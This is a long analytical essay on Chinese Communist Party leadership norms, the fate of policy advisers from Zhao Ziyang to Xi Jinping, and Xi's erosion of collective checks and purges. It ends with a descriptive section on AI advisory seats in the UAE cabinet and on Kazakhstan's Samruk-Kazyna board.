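Leaders also developed customs that they never wrote down. The table combines details from Miller, Shirk and Czin (2025), in *Burying Deng*.

| Norm | Written or custom | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| A party congress every five years and a Central Committee meeting every year | Written, in the party constitution | Whether these meetings could refuse the leader anything |
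| Collective decisions on major issues | Written, in the 1980 principles and the party constitution | Who would enforce it |
| Division of responsibilities among Standing Committee members | Principle written, allocation by custom | Who could look into a colleague's field |
| Retirement ages and a limit of two five-year terms in one position | Written, for officials at various levels | The general secretary and the Politburo |
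| Two terms for the state president | Written, in the state constitution | The leadership of the party and the army |
| Retirement from the Politburo at 70, lowered to 68 in 2002 | Custom | Exceptions for the leader |
| No corruption charges against members of the Standing Committee or the Military Commission, even after retirement | Custom, never announced | Ordinary Politburo members |

Czin observes that the least important rules were the most explicit. A written rule fixed the date of the party congress, while only custom required the general secretary to retire. The immunity of top leaders was so informal that Czin can infer it only from the fact that none were prosecuted. It did not protect other Politburo members, such as the Beijing party secretary, whom Jiang Zemin brought down, and the Shanghai party secretary, whom Hu Jintao brought down.

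Leaders also used the customs against rivals. Jiang introduced the age limit of 70 in 1997, which removed his rival Qiao Shi, but exempted himself at 71. The lower limit of 68 removed another rival, Li Ruihuan, in 2002. In 2007 it also forced out Jiang's close ally Zeng Qinghong, so by then it was more than a pretext for removing rivals.

The rule against punishing mistaken speech was tested in 1987. The journalist Liu Binyan, known for exposing corrupt officials, had risen to a senior post in the writers' association in 1984 because Hu Yaobang told the party's personnel department not to interfere in the association's elections. When Hu fell, the party expelled Liu within days, along with the physicist Fang Lizhi and the writer Wang Ruowang. Deng had called for expulsions a few weeks earlier. The party said the three had attacked its basic principles, so the rule about honest mistakes did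 not protect them. Liu Shaoqi had similarly denied Peng Dehuai the right to criticize.

### Did the rules bind anyone?

The political scientist Andrew Nathan made the best-known case that Chinese politics had become institutionalized. He published it in 2003, just after Hu Jintao succeeded Jiang in the People's Republic's most orderly transfer of power. Fewsmith (2021), in *Balances, Norms and Institutions*, summarizes Nathan's explanation before arguing against it. According to Nathan, norms increasingly governed succession, merit mattered more and faction less, party and state bodies had become more specialized, and citizens had more ways to take part in politics.

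Working from documents, Miller similarly concluded that the collective system remained in place. Party constitutions and congress reports had endorsed collective leadership since 1982, and in Xi Jinping's first term state media still described the leadership in the phrases they had used under Hu. Xi chaired three new bodies that spanned several policy fields, but at least two other Standing Committee members sat on each, which Miller thought diluted his control. Her evidence is largely the party's own presentation of itself, and she acknowledges that the Chinese scholars she cites wrote partly to serve its image of unanimity. In March 2018 the legislature abolished the presidential term limit.

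Fewsmith argues that a rule is an institution only if someone outside the power struggle can enforce it, and that the party never allowed such enforcement. He finds instead norms, which leaders could bend, and "balances", the informal division of key posts among powerful people. As evidence, he notes that Premier Zhao Ziyang could not choose the head of the State Planning Commission, then the most important economic agency, because doing so would have upset the balance between Deng and Chen Yun. Hu Yaobang was supposed to oversee ideology as general secretary, but he could not control the party's propaganda department.

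Even Hu Jintao's succession looks more personal on this account. Deng had picked Hu in the early 1990s, and the Standing Committee approved the choice. When Jiang forced Qiao Shi to retire in 1997, Qiao told senior party members about that choice, which made it very hard for Jiang to install his own candidate. Jiang still got two more protégés onto the Standing Committee in 2002, when it grew from seven members to nine. He also remained head of the Military Commission until 2004, and Hu was never able to appoint his own followers as its vice chairmen in his ten years as general secretary.

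Joseph Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022) extends the criticism to the years just after Mao's death. Torigian disputes the view that Deng won power because party bodies weighed his policies against his rivals' and preferred them. He emphasizes Deng's prestige among veterans, the use of damaging stories about people's pasts, and control of the army and security forces. In October 1976, for example, Mao's successor Hua Guofeng and his allies arrested Mao's widow and three other leading radicals without first holding a Politburo vote. Deng's later position is also hard to explain by formal rules, since he gave up his seat on the Standing Committee in 1987 but the leadership privately agreed to keep referring the most important questions to him.

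Fewsmith and Torigian have the stronger case about where power lay, but that doesn't make the norms meaningless. Czin, who calls the institutions a façade, accepts that they channeled elite politics for a time, and Zeng Qinghong's retirement is an example. The norms seem to have held while several people were strong enough to make breaking them risky, which is roughly what Boix and Svolik's theory predicts. While Xi was still heir apparent, Svolik wrote that the party would expect him to serve no more than two terms.

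### Zhao Ziyang's research institutes

The balance of power among leaders in the 1980s gave some advisers unusual freedom. Zhao could not control the State Planning Commission, which is presumably one reason he turned to young researchers for advice. Many of them had spent years in villages during the Cultural Revolution.

Some of them formed a group to study rural problems at the start of the decade. Their early sponsors were Du Runsheng, a veteran agricultural official, and Deng Liqun, who later ran the propaganda department and became one of the reformers' main opponents. In 1981 the group surveyed a prefecture in Anhui province where families had begun to farm collective land under contract. Many officials saw this as a retreat from socialism. The researchers reported that contract farming worked, and their findings reached Zhao and strengthened the case for allowing it everywhere. By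 the middle of the decade, people from this network ran an institute for economic reform, directed by Chen Yizi, under a state commission that Zhao headed. Others worked in a rural development institute under Du.

These advisers could tell Zhao that his own officials were wrong. In 1986 a team from Chen's institute visited Hungary and Yugoslavia and returned with doubts about freeing prices quickly, which another group working for the government had proposed. Zhao shelved the proposal that year. The institutes also surveyed factories and polled the public, so they did not depend on what ministries chose to tell them. The advisers had much less room to question the party's monopoly on power, and their findings seldom threatened Zhao himself. Critics later accused some economists around him of playing down the danger of inflation in 1988, when he favored fast growth. Consumer prices rose by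 almost a fifth that year.

In 1988 Li Peng, the new premier and a rival of Zhao's, took over the commission that Chen's institute belonged to. The institute carried on, and its staff still looked to Zhao, who had become general secretary. For the moment, Zhao's support mattered more than Li's formal authority over the institute.

Zhao's fall ended this arrangement. In May 1989, while students were occupying Tiananmen Square, he opposed Deng's decision to impose martial law. On May 19 Chen's institute and three allied organizations issued a public statement criticizing the leadership's handling of the protests. The army suppressed the protests on the night of June 3, and later that month the party dismissed Zhao, who remained under house arrest until his death in 2005. Chen escaped abroad with a warrant out for his arrest. Zhao's closest aide, Bao Tong, who directed the party's office for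 political reform, received a seven-year prison sentence. The government disbanded Chen's institute and then Du's research center.

The authorities could say they were punishing a political act, not research, and this was partly true, since the institutes had openly taken sides. But they closed whole organizations, including teams whose work on grain or factory wages had nothing to do with the protests. Researchers who had already found other patrons did better. Wang Qishan, who had run the rural development institute, left for a state investment company in 1988. He eventually joined the Standing Committee and directed Xi's campaign against corruption.

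One intervention after June 1989 does look like protection. Hard-liners wanted to expel several veterans who had sympathized with the students, including Du Runsheng and Li Rui, who had lost his post after Lushan. According to later accounts from their circle, Chen Yun stopped the expulsions by warning that the party would only have to reverse the verdicts later. Chen had opposed much of what these men stood for, and his argument drew on the party's experience with verdicts like the one on Peng. He saved their party membership but did nothing to save the institutes.

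### Mutual concessions under Hu Jintao

Under Hu Jintao, general secretary from 2002 to 2012, the members of the Standing Committee were about as secure as an autocrat's allies can be. Each had his own field, such as propaganda or the police and courts, and none expected to face prosecution. The earlier illustration of how exposure harms an ally would suggest that people this secure could risk having honest advisers.

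Shirk argues that Hu and his colleagues used their security to leave one another alone. Each bureaucracy had a patron on the Standing Committee who pressed for more money, staff and influence. The leaders were reluctant to question one another because they feared an open split, so they reached consensus by logrolling, each supporting the others' demands in return for support of his own. Economic reform stalled, policies changed course erratically, and corruption spread. In her later book *Overreach* (2022), Shirk applies the argument to foreign policy and repression, where agencies responsible for security, propaganda and maritime claims pushed for tougher measures and nobody held them back.

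An example with invented numbers shows how nine sensible people could do this. Suppose each member has a project that is worth 3 to him and costs every member, including himself, 0.5. Each project does more harm than good, because its total cost is 4.5. If all nine projects go ahead, each member gets 3 − 4.5, or −1.5. If they were all canceled, each would get 0. But a member who blocks a colleague's project saves only 0.5, and he loses 2.5 if the colleague retaliates by blocking his.

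An honest report on one project would change nothing here, even if every member believed it, because the members already know enough about that project but have no way to give up all nine projects together. An adviser could help only by reporting on every project at once, and no single member would have reason to commission that report. Zhao welcomed his researchers' criticism of other people's policies because he wanted to win arguments about them, but members of Hu's Standing Committee mostly wanted to avoid such arguments.

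The official description of the system was quite different. In a 2013 book on collective leadership that Miller summarizes, the Tsinghua economist Hu Angang wrote that the leaders shared information fully, frankly and on time. He also noted that each leader had his own information channels and that the committee should show the public only a collective image. Czin describes the result as separate chains of command that did not communicate, and says the Military Commission had the same problem after the heads of the armed services joined it in 2004. This agrees with Jost's finding that post-Mao leaders chose siloed institutions.

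Corruption strengthened this mutual silence, which Czin compares to mutually assured destruction. He adds that a truly honest official would probably have aroused suspicion. An honest adviser would probably have done so too.

News of the scandal that broke this peace reached the leaders from outside their own channels. Bo Xilai, the party secretary of Chongqing and a Politburo member, had been campaigning openly for higher office, and neither Hu nor the Standing Committee stopped him. In February 2012 his police chief, who had quarreled with him and feared for his life, drove to the American consulate in Chengdu with information that Bo's wife might have been involved in the murder of a British businessman. Shirk writes that the leaders could no longer ignore the case once the United States and Britain were involved. They used it to bring Bo down.

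Collective leadership may not be the only cause of the paralysis. Fewsmith attributes much of it to Jiang, who kept influencing appointments after he retired, and Shirk mentions Hu's modest personality. Jiang's hold on the army and on personnel would have hampered Hu under almost any rules. But the logrolling argument, unlike these explanations, accounts for why the other members kept out of one another's fields.

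Some insiders did speak bluntly. In 2012 Deng Yuwen, deputy editor of the Central Party School's newspaper, wrote that China's modernization had made no progress under Hu and his premier, Wen Jiabao, and had perhaps lost ground. Both men were about to leave office. The next year he lost his post after arguing in the *Financial Times* that China should abandon North Korea.

From Lushan to the end of the Hu years, advisers depended on patrons for protection. The written rule that came closest to covering them did not save Liu Binyan, and no rule prevented the closing of the institutes. The rules and customs probably helped indirectly, by making it harder for any one leader to remove the others. While Zhao and Chen Yun both held power, economists who disagreed about prices and planning could each find a leader who would listen, and neither patron could silence the other's people. The leadership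 therefore heard more than one view, although each adviser's safety depended on one man's career. Under Hu there were still several patrons, but an adviser whose findings embarrassed all of them had no one to protect him.

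## How the checks gave way under Xi Jinping

Xi Jinping became general secretary in November 2012, nine months after Bo Xilai's police chief drove to the American consulate. The outgoing leaders gave Xi a stronger start than Hu Jintao had received. They cut the Standing Committee from nine members to seven and left the new head of the police and courts off it. Hu also handed over the chairmanship of the Central Military Commission immediately, whereas Jiang Zemin had held on to it for almost two years after Hu became general secretary. Xi then broke the customs of collective leadership one at a time, and each time some people had the standing to object.

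### The retired leaders and the "core" title

Xi first broke the custom that shielded Standing Committee members from prosecution. In July 2014 the party announced an investigation of Zhou Yongkang, who had run the police and courts under Hu, and in June 2015 a court sentenced him to life in prison. Two retired vice chairmen of the Military Commission, Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong, were purged in the same period.

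Other retired leaders had the most to fear from the precedent. The *Financial Times* reported in 2014 that Jiang had sent Xi a message asking him to limit the campaign. If Jiang did send it, it did not save Zhou, although neither Jiang nor Hu ever faced charges. Serving leaders had less reason to help Zhou, who had been close to Bo and whose fall freed posts in the police and the oil industry that their own followers could fill.

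Early in 2016 provincial party secretaries began calling Xi the "core" of the leadership. Deng had used the term for Mao, himself and Jiang, but Hu never received it. Some secretaries adopted it within weeks while others held back, and by spring it had become rare in the official press. The pause may have reflected resistance, or Xi may have been finding out who would volunteer. In October the Central Committee gave Xi the title.

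At the same meeting, the Central Committee approved new norms for political life inside the party. They required collective leadership, forbade any organization or individual to violate it for any reason, and prohibited reprisals against members who reported wrongdoing. An ally who wanted to defend a colleague or an adviser therefore had a recent text to cite. But the committee never defined the powers of a "core," so its members could vote for both the title and the norms without admitting that they might conflict.

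Succession planning broke down next. In July 2017 the party removed Sun Zhengcai, one of the two Politburo members young enough to be groomed as Xi's heir. At the party congress that autumn, the other, Hu Chunhua, failed to reach the Standing Committee, and no one who did was young enough to succeed Xi and serve two terms.

Xi had also changed how the party chose the Politburo. In 2007 and 2012 several hundred senior officials voted on the candidates in a straw poll. The result was not binding, but a poll can reveal that many officials share an opinion without any of them having to voice it. In 2017 Xi dropped the poll, on the grounds that people had bought and traded votes. According to the official account, he instead spoke individually to 57 current and retired leaders. Someone who objected to a candidate could now tell only Xi and would not learn who agreed, much like the ally who receives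 a sealed copy of the economist's report.

### The end of the presidential term limit

The two-term limit on the state presidency was one of the few explicit rules governing China's top leadership. The Politburo began work on constitutional amendments in the autumn of 2017, and the Central Committee discussed them in January 2018. The public learned of the plan to remove the term limit on February 25, eight days before the legislature met. On March 11 the deputies abolished the limit by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions.

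The Politburo and the Central Committee had months to object, and some of their members had a selfish reason to, since the change closed off their chance of the top job. No member is known to have spoken against it. The publicly known objections came from people who held no office. Li Datong, a former newspaper editor, wrote to Beijing's deputies urging them to vote no. That summer the law professor Xu Zhangrun published an essay calling for the limit's return. His university suspended him the next year and dismissed him in 2020, after the police had briefly detained him.

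The vote is poor evidence of what the deputies wanted, like the applause in the dictator's dilemma, which an unpopular ruler also receives. Suppose an observer thought there was a 40% chance that most deputies sincerely favored the change, and a 99% chance that they would pass it even if they did not. The vote should raise his estimate of sincere support only to 40.2%.

The change also had a respectable defense. The presidency is largely ceremonial, and neither the general secretary nor the chairman of the Military Commission had a written term limit. Supporters said the change only brought the three posts into line, and the *People's Daily* denied that it meant lifelong tenure. Under Hu's generation, custom would have aligned the posts by requiring the leader to give up all three.

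### The Politburo of 2022

At the 2022 congress Xi took a third term and replaced almost everyone who had a following of his own. The table uses figures from *Changes of Factional Dynamics under Xi Jinping*, in which Guoguang Wu counts the networks in each Politburo. Wu is a political scientist who wrote speeches for Zhao Ziyang's leadership in the 1980s. He bases his categories on career histories and concedes that people can dispute individual cases.

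| Politburo | Members tied to Hu or the Communist Youth League | Members tied to Jiang or Shanghai | Members tied mainly to Xi | Members purged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2017 | 9 of 25 | 8 | None beyond dispute | 1 |
| 2017–2022 | 3 of 25 | At least 7, most of whom Xi seems to have trusted | At least 12 | None |
| Since 2022 | Virtually none | Virtually none with a separate network | Nearly all of 24 | 3 by April 2026 |

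As Wu (2025) describes in *The Dictator's Dilemma toward the 21st Party Congress*, Xi himself headed the group that assessed candidates for the Central Committee and told it to put political standards first. The party sent out 45 teams, and those that went to the provinces each interviewed more than 1,400 people on average. Every team needed the group's approval at each stage.

The customary retirement age of 68 now applied to some people and not others. Zhang Youxia, the senior general, stayed on at 72 and the diplomat Wang Yi at 69, while Premier Li Keqiang and his Standing Committee colleague Wang Yang retired at 67. Hu Chunhua lost his Politburo seat at 59. On the last day of the congress, attendants led Hu Jintao from the platform on camera. State media said he was unwell, and outsiders have not been able to establish whether there was another reason.

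The people leaving had little to bargain with by then. Li Keqiang had run the government for nearly ten years without being able to change Xi's economic agenda, and he commanded no troops. Their replacements owed their promotions to Xi. Wu compares the change to Xi going from elder brother to father in a family. Premier Li Qiang and the party's chief administrator, Cai Qi, have followers of their own, but Wu treats these groups as branches of Xi's.

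### The purges since 2023

Purges increased even after Xi had surrounded himself with his own appointees. Wu counted 47 of the 376 Central Committee members and alternates, or 12.5%, whom the party had punished or placed under investigation by April 2026, compared with 5.3% at the same point in Xi's first term. Wu's two articles give different figures for the second term, 0.8% and 2.13%, but both are far below 12.5%. Another 25 to 30 members had been out of public view for unusually long periods without any announcement.

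The Central Military Commission lost most of the seven members it had after the 2022 congress. Purges removed Li Shangfu, the defense minister, in October 2023; Miao Hua, who ran the army's political work, in November 2024; and He Weidong, a vice chairman, in October 2025, leaving four members. On January 24, 2026, state media announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of staff. That left only Xi and the army's discipline chief, Zhang Shengmin, in good standing, according to the Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026), a newsletter on Chinese personnel changes.

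One would have expected Zhang Youxia to be Xi's safest ally, or his most dangerous. He had fought in Vietnam, his father had served with Xi's in the revolutionary war, and Xi had overseen his rise. The army's newspaper accused him and Liu of trampling on the "chairman responsibility system", the rule that the commission's chairman has the final say. Xinhua announced in *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) that on September 21 the Politburo had approved the commission's own reports on their cases and expelled both men from the party and the army. *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026), by CNA, reported that Xinhua now also mentioned "exceptionally large sums of money".

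The Central Committee met from October 26 to 29, 2026, with 279 of its original 376 members and alternates attending. Earlier meetings had already removed some of the 97 who were missing, but officials gave no reason for some of the absences, according to *У Китаї понад чверть членів Центрального комітету не зявилися на пленум* (2026), LB.ua's summary of reporting by *The Guardian*. The committee confirmed 33 expulsions and removed one more member, the financial regulator Li Yunze, from his party posts. Sixteen of the 33 were military cases, according to the list in the communiqué, which 中国侨网 published as *受权发布丨中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026). One was Zhong Shaojun, who had worked for Xi since Xi was a provincial leader in Zhejiang. Two earlier meetings had confirmed 17 expulsions, which brings the total to 50. In November 2025, Wu had expected the number of purged members to reach about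 50 by the eve of the next congress, in late 2027.

The Central Committee elects the Politburo and formally could have refused. In 1957 its Soviet counterpart kept Khrushchev in office when the Presidium tried to remove him. But in October the Central Committee only confirmed punishments that the Politburo had imposed, and the members who voted knew what had happened to those who were missing. It also promoted Zhang Shengmin, the investigator, to the Politburo, where he is the only soldier. The Military Commission still has two members.

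Wu attributes Xi's purges of people he had chosen to competition among the groups below him, which now collect evidence of one another's corruption and bring it to him. When there were rival factions at the top, a leader defended his own people against such attacks. Xi has no rival left, so he can let a subordinate's protégé fall with little harm to his own position. Wu suggests that Zhang Youxia's side helped to bring down He Weidong and Miao Hua, and that Xi then removed Zhang because no other general could balance Zhang. This fits the earlier illustration, in which ministers keep quiet about each other's failures only when they are secure.

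The Asia Society's analysts are more cautious about Zhang. They think he may have gathered more power than Xi would tolerate, let corruption spread in military procurement, or failed to produce the army Xi wanted. They advise caution about rumors that he was plotting a coup or resisting an invasion of Taiwan. Wu's explanation depends on who informed on whom, which no outsider has documented.

### Was Xi losing power in 2025?

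In the summer of 2025 many commentators, especially in Chinese-language media abroad, claimed that party elders and generals were pushing Xi aside. Among other evidence, they cited a Politburo meeting on June 30 that reviewed regulations for the party's central commissions, the bodies through which Xi had run much of his policy. The Jamestown Foundation's *Divergent Implications for Xi's Power From New Party Regulations* explained how the official summary of the meeting could support either that claim or the opposite one.

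One reading is that Xi was losing power and his colleagues were forcing him to follow procedure. In its summary of the meeting, the Politburo told the commissions not to take over other bodies' functions or overstep their bounds, and it left out the usual phrases about Xi as the core and his thought as the guide. Xi was also about to miss the BRICS summit in Brazil. The opposite reading is that the regulations would help him control the bureaucracy. He chaired the meeting, the summary repeated his slogans about centralized leadership, and the call for commissions to stay within their limits could equally be a complaint about clumsy officials. The same Politburo had also omitted the phrases from two of its 27 earlier summaries, both of which dealt with fairly routine business. Xi headed five of ten commissions that probably fell under the regulations, and his appointees headed most of the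 others.

The Jamestown analysis proposed waiting for the Central Committee's meeting that autumn, and later events have supported the view that Xi was still in control. Days before the October 2025 meeting, the party announced that it had expelled nine generals. Many of the rumors had claimed that Zhang Youxia really controlled the army, but three months after the meeting he was under investigation. Xi then led the drafting of the resolution that the Central Committee adopted in October 2026, as 聯合新聞網 reported in *中共從嚴治黨《決定》全文公布*. Wu sees no serious challenge to Xi and expects him to take a fourth term in 2027.

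These events show who prevailed, but not whether there was a struggle. He Weidong and Miao Hua were widely regarded as Xi's men, so somebody may have forced their removal on him before he recovered his position. Even if that happened, regulations on commissions would have restrained him only weakly. Xi chairs the body that reviewed the regulations, and a colleague who caught him breaking them would still have needed a way to punish him.

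The 2026 resolution, which contains strict rules against one-man rule, raises the same problem. Lianhe Zaobao's *中共要求“一把手”不得搞一言堂 不得层层要求维护个人权威* summarizes the rules. A party secretary must give his opinion last, may not replace a collective decision with his own, and may not demand that officials uphold his personal authority. His colleagues must tell him frankly about his faults and report serious ones to the next level up. For a provincial secretary, the next level is Beijing. A Politburo member could report Xi only to the Central Committee, which meets about once a year under the Politburo's direction. The same resolution, which HK01 published as *五中全會《決定》全文公布*, also requires every party member to uphold Xi as the core of the whole party.

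These rules could therefore make provincial leaders listen to more opinions while also strengthening Xi, by giving him another source of information about those leaders. The Central Committee also forbade officials to treat the fields they supervise as "private territory", which is roughly how members of Hu's Standing Committee had treated theirs.

### Why nobody stopped him

Boix and Svolik's model suggests four ways that allies' threat to remove a leader can fail. The allies may not recognize that the leader has broken the bargain, they may not mind, too few may be willing to act, or the leader may be strong enough to survive even if they all act. The main explanations of Xi's rise differ over which of these happened.

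One explanation is that Xi's allies accepted the loss of checks because they agreed that collective leadership had failed. They had watched Hu's colleagues trade favors while corruption spread, and Bo Xilai's open campaign for office had then frightened them, so they wanted a leader who could impose decisions. The arrangements of November 2012 support this explanation, since Hu and Jiang had nothing to gain from a smaller Standing Committee unless they thought the larger one had worked badly. But the allies could want a stronger leader without wanting a permanent one. The explanation fits events well until about 2016, but it fits poorly for 2018, when Xi's colleagues gave up their own prospects, and for 2022, when several of them lost their posts.

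**Ambiguous norms and complicit elites.** On this explanation, there was never a point when all the allies knew that Xi had broken a rule. Nobody had written down Zhou Yongkang's immunity or the retirement age of 68, and the 2018 amendment followed the legal procedure. Officials who gained from a step had reason to call it normal, so too few would have acted in any case. This accounts for the quiet acceptance of Zhou's fall and of the "core" title. It is much less convincing for the term limit, which was in the constitution and understood by everyone. Censors blocked phrases such as "I disagree" on social media after the announcement, so they at least expected the public to understand the change.

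If Fewsmith and Torigian are right that the norms were never institutions, the leader's allies never had a dependable way to hold him to the rules. That would explain why neither the Politburo nor the Central Committee used its formal powers. But the norms did have some effect while several leaders were strong, so a full explanation also has to cover what happened to those leaders.

**Allies with no power base of their own.** In *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022), the political scientist Victor Shih traces the weakness of Xi's colleagues back to Mao. Late in life, Mao replaced experienced, well-connected officials with inexperienced or politically tainted ones, because they could not threaten him. Shih argues that the party's veterans followed a looser version of the same strategy when they picked their successors, which produced two generations of weak leaders. When Xi took over, few of his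 colleagues had the connections to resist him. In the model's terms, the leader already held so much power that he could survive almost any number of desertions.

The allies' weakness best explains the years since 2017, but this explanation has two problems. First, it is circular to call an official weak because he lost. Shih partly avoids this by measuring officials' networks from career data, but those data cannot show whether an old colleague would have taken a risk for an official. Second, some people did have power bases. Zhou had the police and the oil industry, and Xu and Guo had promoted much of the army's senior command. Xi brought them down separately, after they had retired, while the remaining leaders had little to lose.

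The two explanations can therefore each be right about different years. Early on, allies who wanted a stronger leader, or who profited from a rival's fall, let Xi remove the people best able to resist him. By the time the remaining allies had their own reasons to object, they were too weak to stop him. Zhang Youxia's case is consistent with this, since he seems to have had more independent weight than anyone else left on the Politburo and still fell alone. Choosing between the explanations with more confidence would require knowing what people said in the Politburo in 2016 and 2017. Wu calls party politics a black box and says the motives behind its informal dealings are the darkest part. The Soviet minutes on Afghanistan became available only after the Soviet state collapsed, and the Chinese ones may stay closed as long as the party rules.

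### What happened to the advisers

While Xi was removing rivals, the party also changed the rules on what its members could say. In October 2015 it revised its disciplinary code to punish "improper discussion" of the central leadership's major policies when it damaged party unity. It never repealed the 1980 principle that members should not suffer merely for saying something mistaken. An adviser can break the newer rule even when his criticism is correct, because the offense is discussing the policy improperly. One of the first people punished under it was Zhao Xinwei, editor of Xinjiang's official newspaper, whom the party expelled within weeks for opposing its policies in the region. The resolution of October 2026 repeats the ban but also tells members to speak honestly.

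The closest a senior figure came to defending a critic was in early 2016. Ren Zhiqiang, a retired property developer and party member with some 37 million followers online, objected when Xi told the state media to serve the party. Official websites denounced him and the platforms closed his accounts. On March 1 the website of the party's discipline commission published an essay arguing that a thousand yes-men were worth less than one honest adviser. The essay used examples from imperial history and did not mention Ren, but many readers took it as a defense of him because the commission's head was Wang Qishan, a friend of Ren's since their school days and then one of the most powerful men in China. In May the party put Ren on probation for a year, a mild punishment given the tone of the attacks on him.

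In 2020 Ren circulated an essay about the government's handling of the coronavirus in which he likened an unnamed leader, unmistakably Xi, to a naked clown determined to be emperor. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for corruption. Wang had by then left the Standing Committee for the vice presidency, and nobody published anything about honest advisers. The 2020 essay was far more insulting than anything Ren had said in 2016, so Wang's decline may not fully explain why Ren was treated differently. Still, Ren's case resembles that of Zhao Ziyang's researchers, whose safety depended on one man's position. Any protection Wang gave Ren in 2016 also came from friendship, and it is unclear whether he would have protected a stranger.

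Officials could defend someone who reported honestly when the blame fell on lower levels of government. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. Later that month the Supreme People's Court suggested in an essay that the public might have been better off believing such "rumors". After Li died of the disease, investigators from Beijing found the reprimand improper and the police withdrew it. Defending Li did the central leaders no harm and directed public anger towards Wuhan.

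Occasionally a senior leader reported unwelcome findings himself. Xi was to announce victory over extreme poverty in 2020. In May of that year, Li Keqiang told a press conference that 600 million Chinese had a monthly income of about 1,000 yuan (roughly $140), and the statistics bureau then backed his figure. Li was already known for gauging the economy by rail freight, electricity use and bank lending because he doubted official output figures. Wu finds no comparable initiative from Li Qiang, who replaced him as premier in 2023 and has stayed within Xi's framework. In 2024 the government stopped holding the premier's annual press conference, one of the few occasions when a leader other than Xi could say something that everyone heard at once.

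The government also published less data in 2023. That August, after youth unemployment had reached a record 21.3%, the statistics bureau suspended the series. It resumed publication the next January with a new method that left out students and produced a lower figure. There are reasonable arguments for the new definition, but economists could no longer compare the two years.

The authorities then punished economists. Zhu Hengpeng was deputy director of the economics institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's main think tank in its field. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the authorities detained him in the spring of 2024 after he criticized Xi's economic management in a private chat group. The academy also replaced the institute's two top officials. Whatever the reasons, other directors will have noticed that they could lose their own posts over a subordinate's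 remarks. They now have a reason to silence outspoken subordinates before anyone else does.

Gao Shanwen, the chief economist of a state-owned brokerage, had advised the government on economic policy. In December 2024 he told an audience in Washington that China's growth over the previous two or three years might have averaged about 2% a year, while the official figures were close to 5%. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the next month that Xi had ordered the authorities to discipline him, and that they had banned him from speaking publicly for an unspecified time. Online platforms had already restricted Fu Peng, a chief economist at another brokerage, after a gloomy talk about weak demand. In December 2024 the brokers' industry association also told firms that their chief economists should help build confidence, and that firms should discipline those who repeatedly made improper remarks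 and dismiss them if necessary.

Nobody in the senior leadership visibly defended Zhu, Gao or Fu. Gao's estimate would have embarrassed almost everyone who might have defended them, because the premier answers for growth, provincial leaders had supplied many of the figures, and the party's propagandists had publicized them. Unlike the economists of the 1980s, Gao had no rival leader to turn to. A Politburo member who took his side would have been disputing a figure that Xi had endorsed, while colleagues were looking for evidence of disloyalty.

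However, the silence does not prove that nobody intervened. The accounts of Zhu's detention and of Xi's order about Gao come from unnamed sources, and officials have confirmed neither. A patron would probably intervene privately, as Chen Yun apparently did for Du Runsheng and Li Rui after 1989, which the public learned only years later. Gao reportedly kept his job when the ban began, perhaps because someone spoke for him or because Xi thought a ban was enough.

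## An AI adviser that answers to a ruling council

Foreign reporters heard about the ban on Gao Shanwen within weeks. An AI adviser's answers are easier to change discreetly, because whoever controls its settings can do it without anyone losing a job. One government has given an AI system a seat in its cabinet, and another has put one on the board of a state holding company. Both bodies have members who might object if someone altered the adviser, though neither is a politburo.

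### The seats in the Emirates and Kazakhstan

The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies. Its president is the ruler of Abu Dhabi and its prime minister is the ruler of Dubai. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced with the president's approval that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, it would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. It would analyze their decisions in real time and give technical advice.

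Sheikh Mohammed did not say who built the system, who writes its standing instructions, or what would happen if it advised against something the ministers wanted. The two rulers who agreed on the seat can presumably abolish it. An advisory member has no vote, so ministers can ignore its advice without having to record a disagreement. In January 2026 the Cabinet's secretary-general told a panel at Davos that AI may inform decisions but that people must keep the authority to make them (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). Little is public about what the system has done since then.

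Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president and the president's brother, may have the most influence over the system. He chairs the Ministerial Development Council, which the prime minister renamed the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development in 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*, the council reviews policies and laws before they reach the Cabinet and supervises the adoption of AI across the federal government. The council also receives the system's advice, but the government has not said who can edit the system.

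The federation shares power through its highest body, the Federal Supreme Council. The council consists of the seven rulers, and its substantive decisions need five votes, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Each ruler also has an independent power base in his own emirate. These rulers are the allies best able to defend the AI system, but the prime minister did not include their council among the bodies it would join. Only the ruler of Dubai, who heads the Cabinet, would hear its advice in those bodies.

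Kazakhstan's SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) has a stronger position on paper because it can vote. It sits on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, a state fund that holds the country's main railway, oil, gas and power companies. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) puts the fund's assets at $96 billion. The government, the fund's only shareholder, elected SKAI to the board on September 26, 2025. The fund's launch notice, *First in the Region* (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025), called it a "digital independent member". The *Board of Directors* chapter of the fund's 2025 report counts eight directors, including four independent directors who are all human, and lists SKAI simply as a member. A draft listing document on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong exchange's disclosure site, calls it an additional member "on a pilot basis".

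Kazakhstan's financial regulator does not think SKAI can be a director. A shareholders' association asked it about the appointment and published the reply, which TASS (2026) reported in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*. The regulator said that only a natural person may sit on a board and that an independent director needs professional judgment, personal responsibility and freedom from conflicts of interest. It also noted that Samruk-Kazyna's governance code had no rules on AI. The fund kept SKAI anyway and still listed it on the board's web page in May 2026.

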